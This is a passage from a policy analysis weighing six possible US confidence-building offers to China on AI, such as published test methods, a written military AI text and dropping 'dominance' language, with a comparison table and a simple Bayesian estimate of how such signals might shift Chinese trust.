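The United States would give up little by publishing test methods. CAISI already describes its methods in its reports, and an international network of government institutes has published key practices for evaluating AI, according to NIST. China can read all of this, and no one can withdraw a method once it is published. But CAISI keeps some test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Washington could publish the procedure and scoring rules without those questions, and Chinese scientists could then repeat a test on models from both countries using their own questions.

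A written text of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would at least show what the two leaders had agreed. If it only repeated Bessent's words, it would constrain neither military. If it defined "major" operations and specified what a commander must see before approving one, it would limit how fast the Pentagon could automate. Beijing could hardly check whether the Pentagon complied. Officers would be slower to abandon a rule in a published directive than one they had only heard about on television, though a defense secretary could rewrite the directive.

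Dropping "dominance" from official documents seems the least meaningful of the six offers, because even a government seeking only dominance would have reason to stop using the word. Amending Executive Order 14179 would mean slightly more, since it would change an instruction as well as a slogan. The change might also help people in China who argue for guardrails. It would probably anger some of Trump's supporters, and he or his successor could quickly restore the word.

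| Offer | Cost to a government seeking only dominance | Visibility to China | Durability | Compatibility with a US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use pledge with a year's protection from new sanctions | Medium | Medium: sanctions show, quiet use of the information does not | Low, or medium with a statute | High |
| Separate channel for AI risk | Low | High | Low | High |
| Export exemption for unpublished safety tools and testing | Medium | High | Low, except for repairs already installed | Medium |
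| Published test methods | Low | High | High | High |
| Written military text with definitions | Medium | High for the text, low for compliance | Medium | Medium |
| No more "dominance" in official documents | Low | High | Low | High |

### What cheap offers can prove

A government seeking only dominance would give up very little by making three of the six offers, so those three are the weakest evidence of American intentions, as Quek's experiments would suggest. They are also the easiest to reconcile with an American lead.

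Several weak signals could add up to a strong one. Suppose an honest government is 1.2 times as likely as a dishonest one to make each of the six offers. If the six decisions were independent, an honest government would be about three times as likely to make all six offers, and China's estimate of American honesty would rise from 0.3 to 0.56, enough even for the mutual restraint in the first worked example. But Washington would probably decide on all six at one meeting, as a package to please Beijing before a summit. The offers would then count as one signal, and the estimate would rise only to 0.34. Six offers made over several years, some of them by officials who dislike each other, would persuade China more than the same six announced together.

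Binding limits on American developers would require a greater sacrifice and be more convincing to China, but the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

The objection is weaker against the non-use pledge and separate talks, which are meant to make an agreement safer for China whatever it thinks of Trump.

The United States could also come to lose a lot by breaking a pledge that took little to make. Suppose each Chinese warning is worth 3 units to the United States, and Washington expects two a year for the next three years. Breaking the pledge to punish one company would put warnings worth 18 units at risk, and even a government that cared only about dominance would want a good deal in return. At the start, when no warning has arrived and Washington doubts that any will, it has almost nothing to lose by breaking the pledge. A statute would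 be most needed in those first months, but Congress probably wouldn't have passed one by then.
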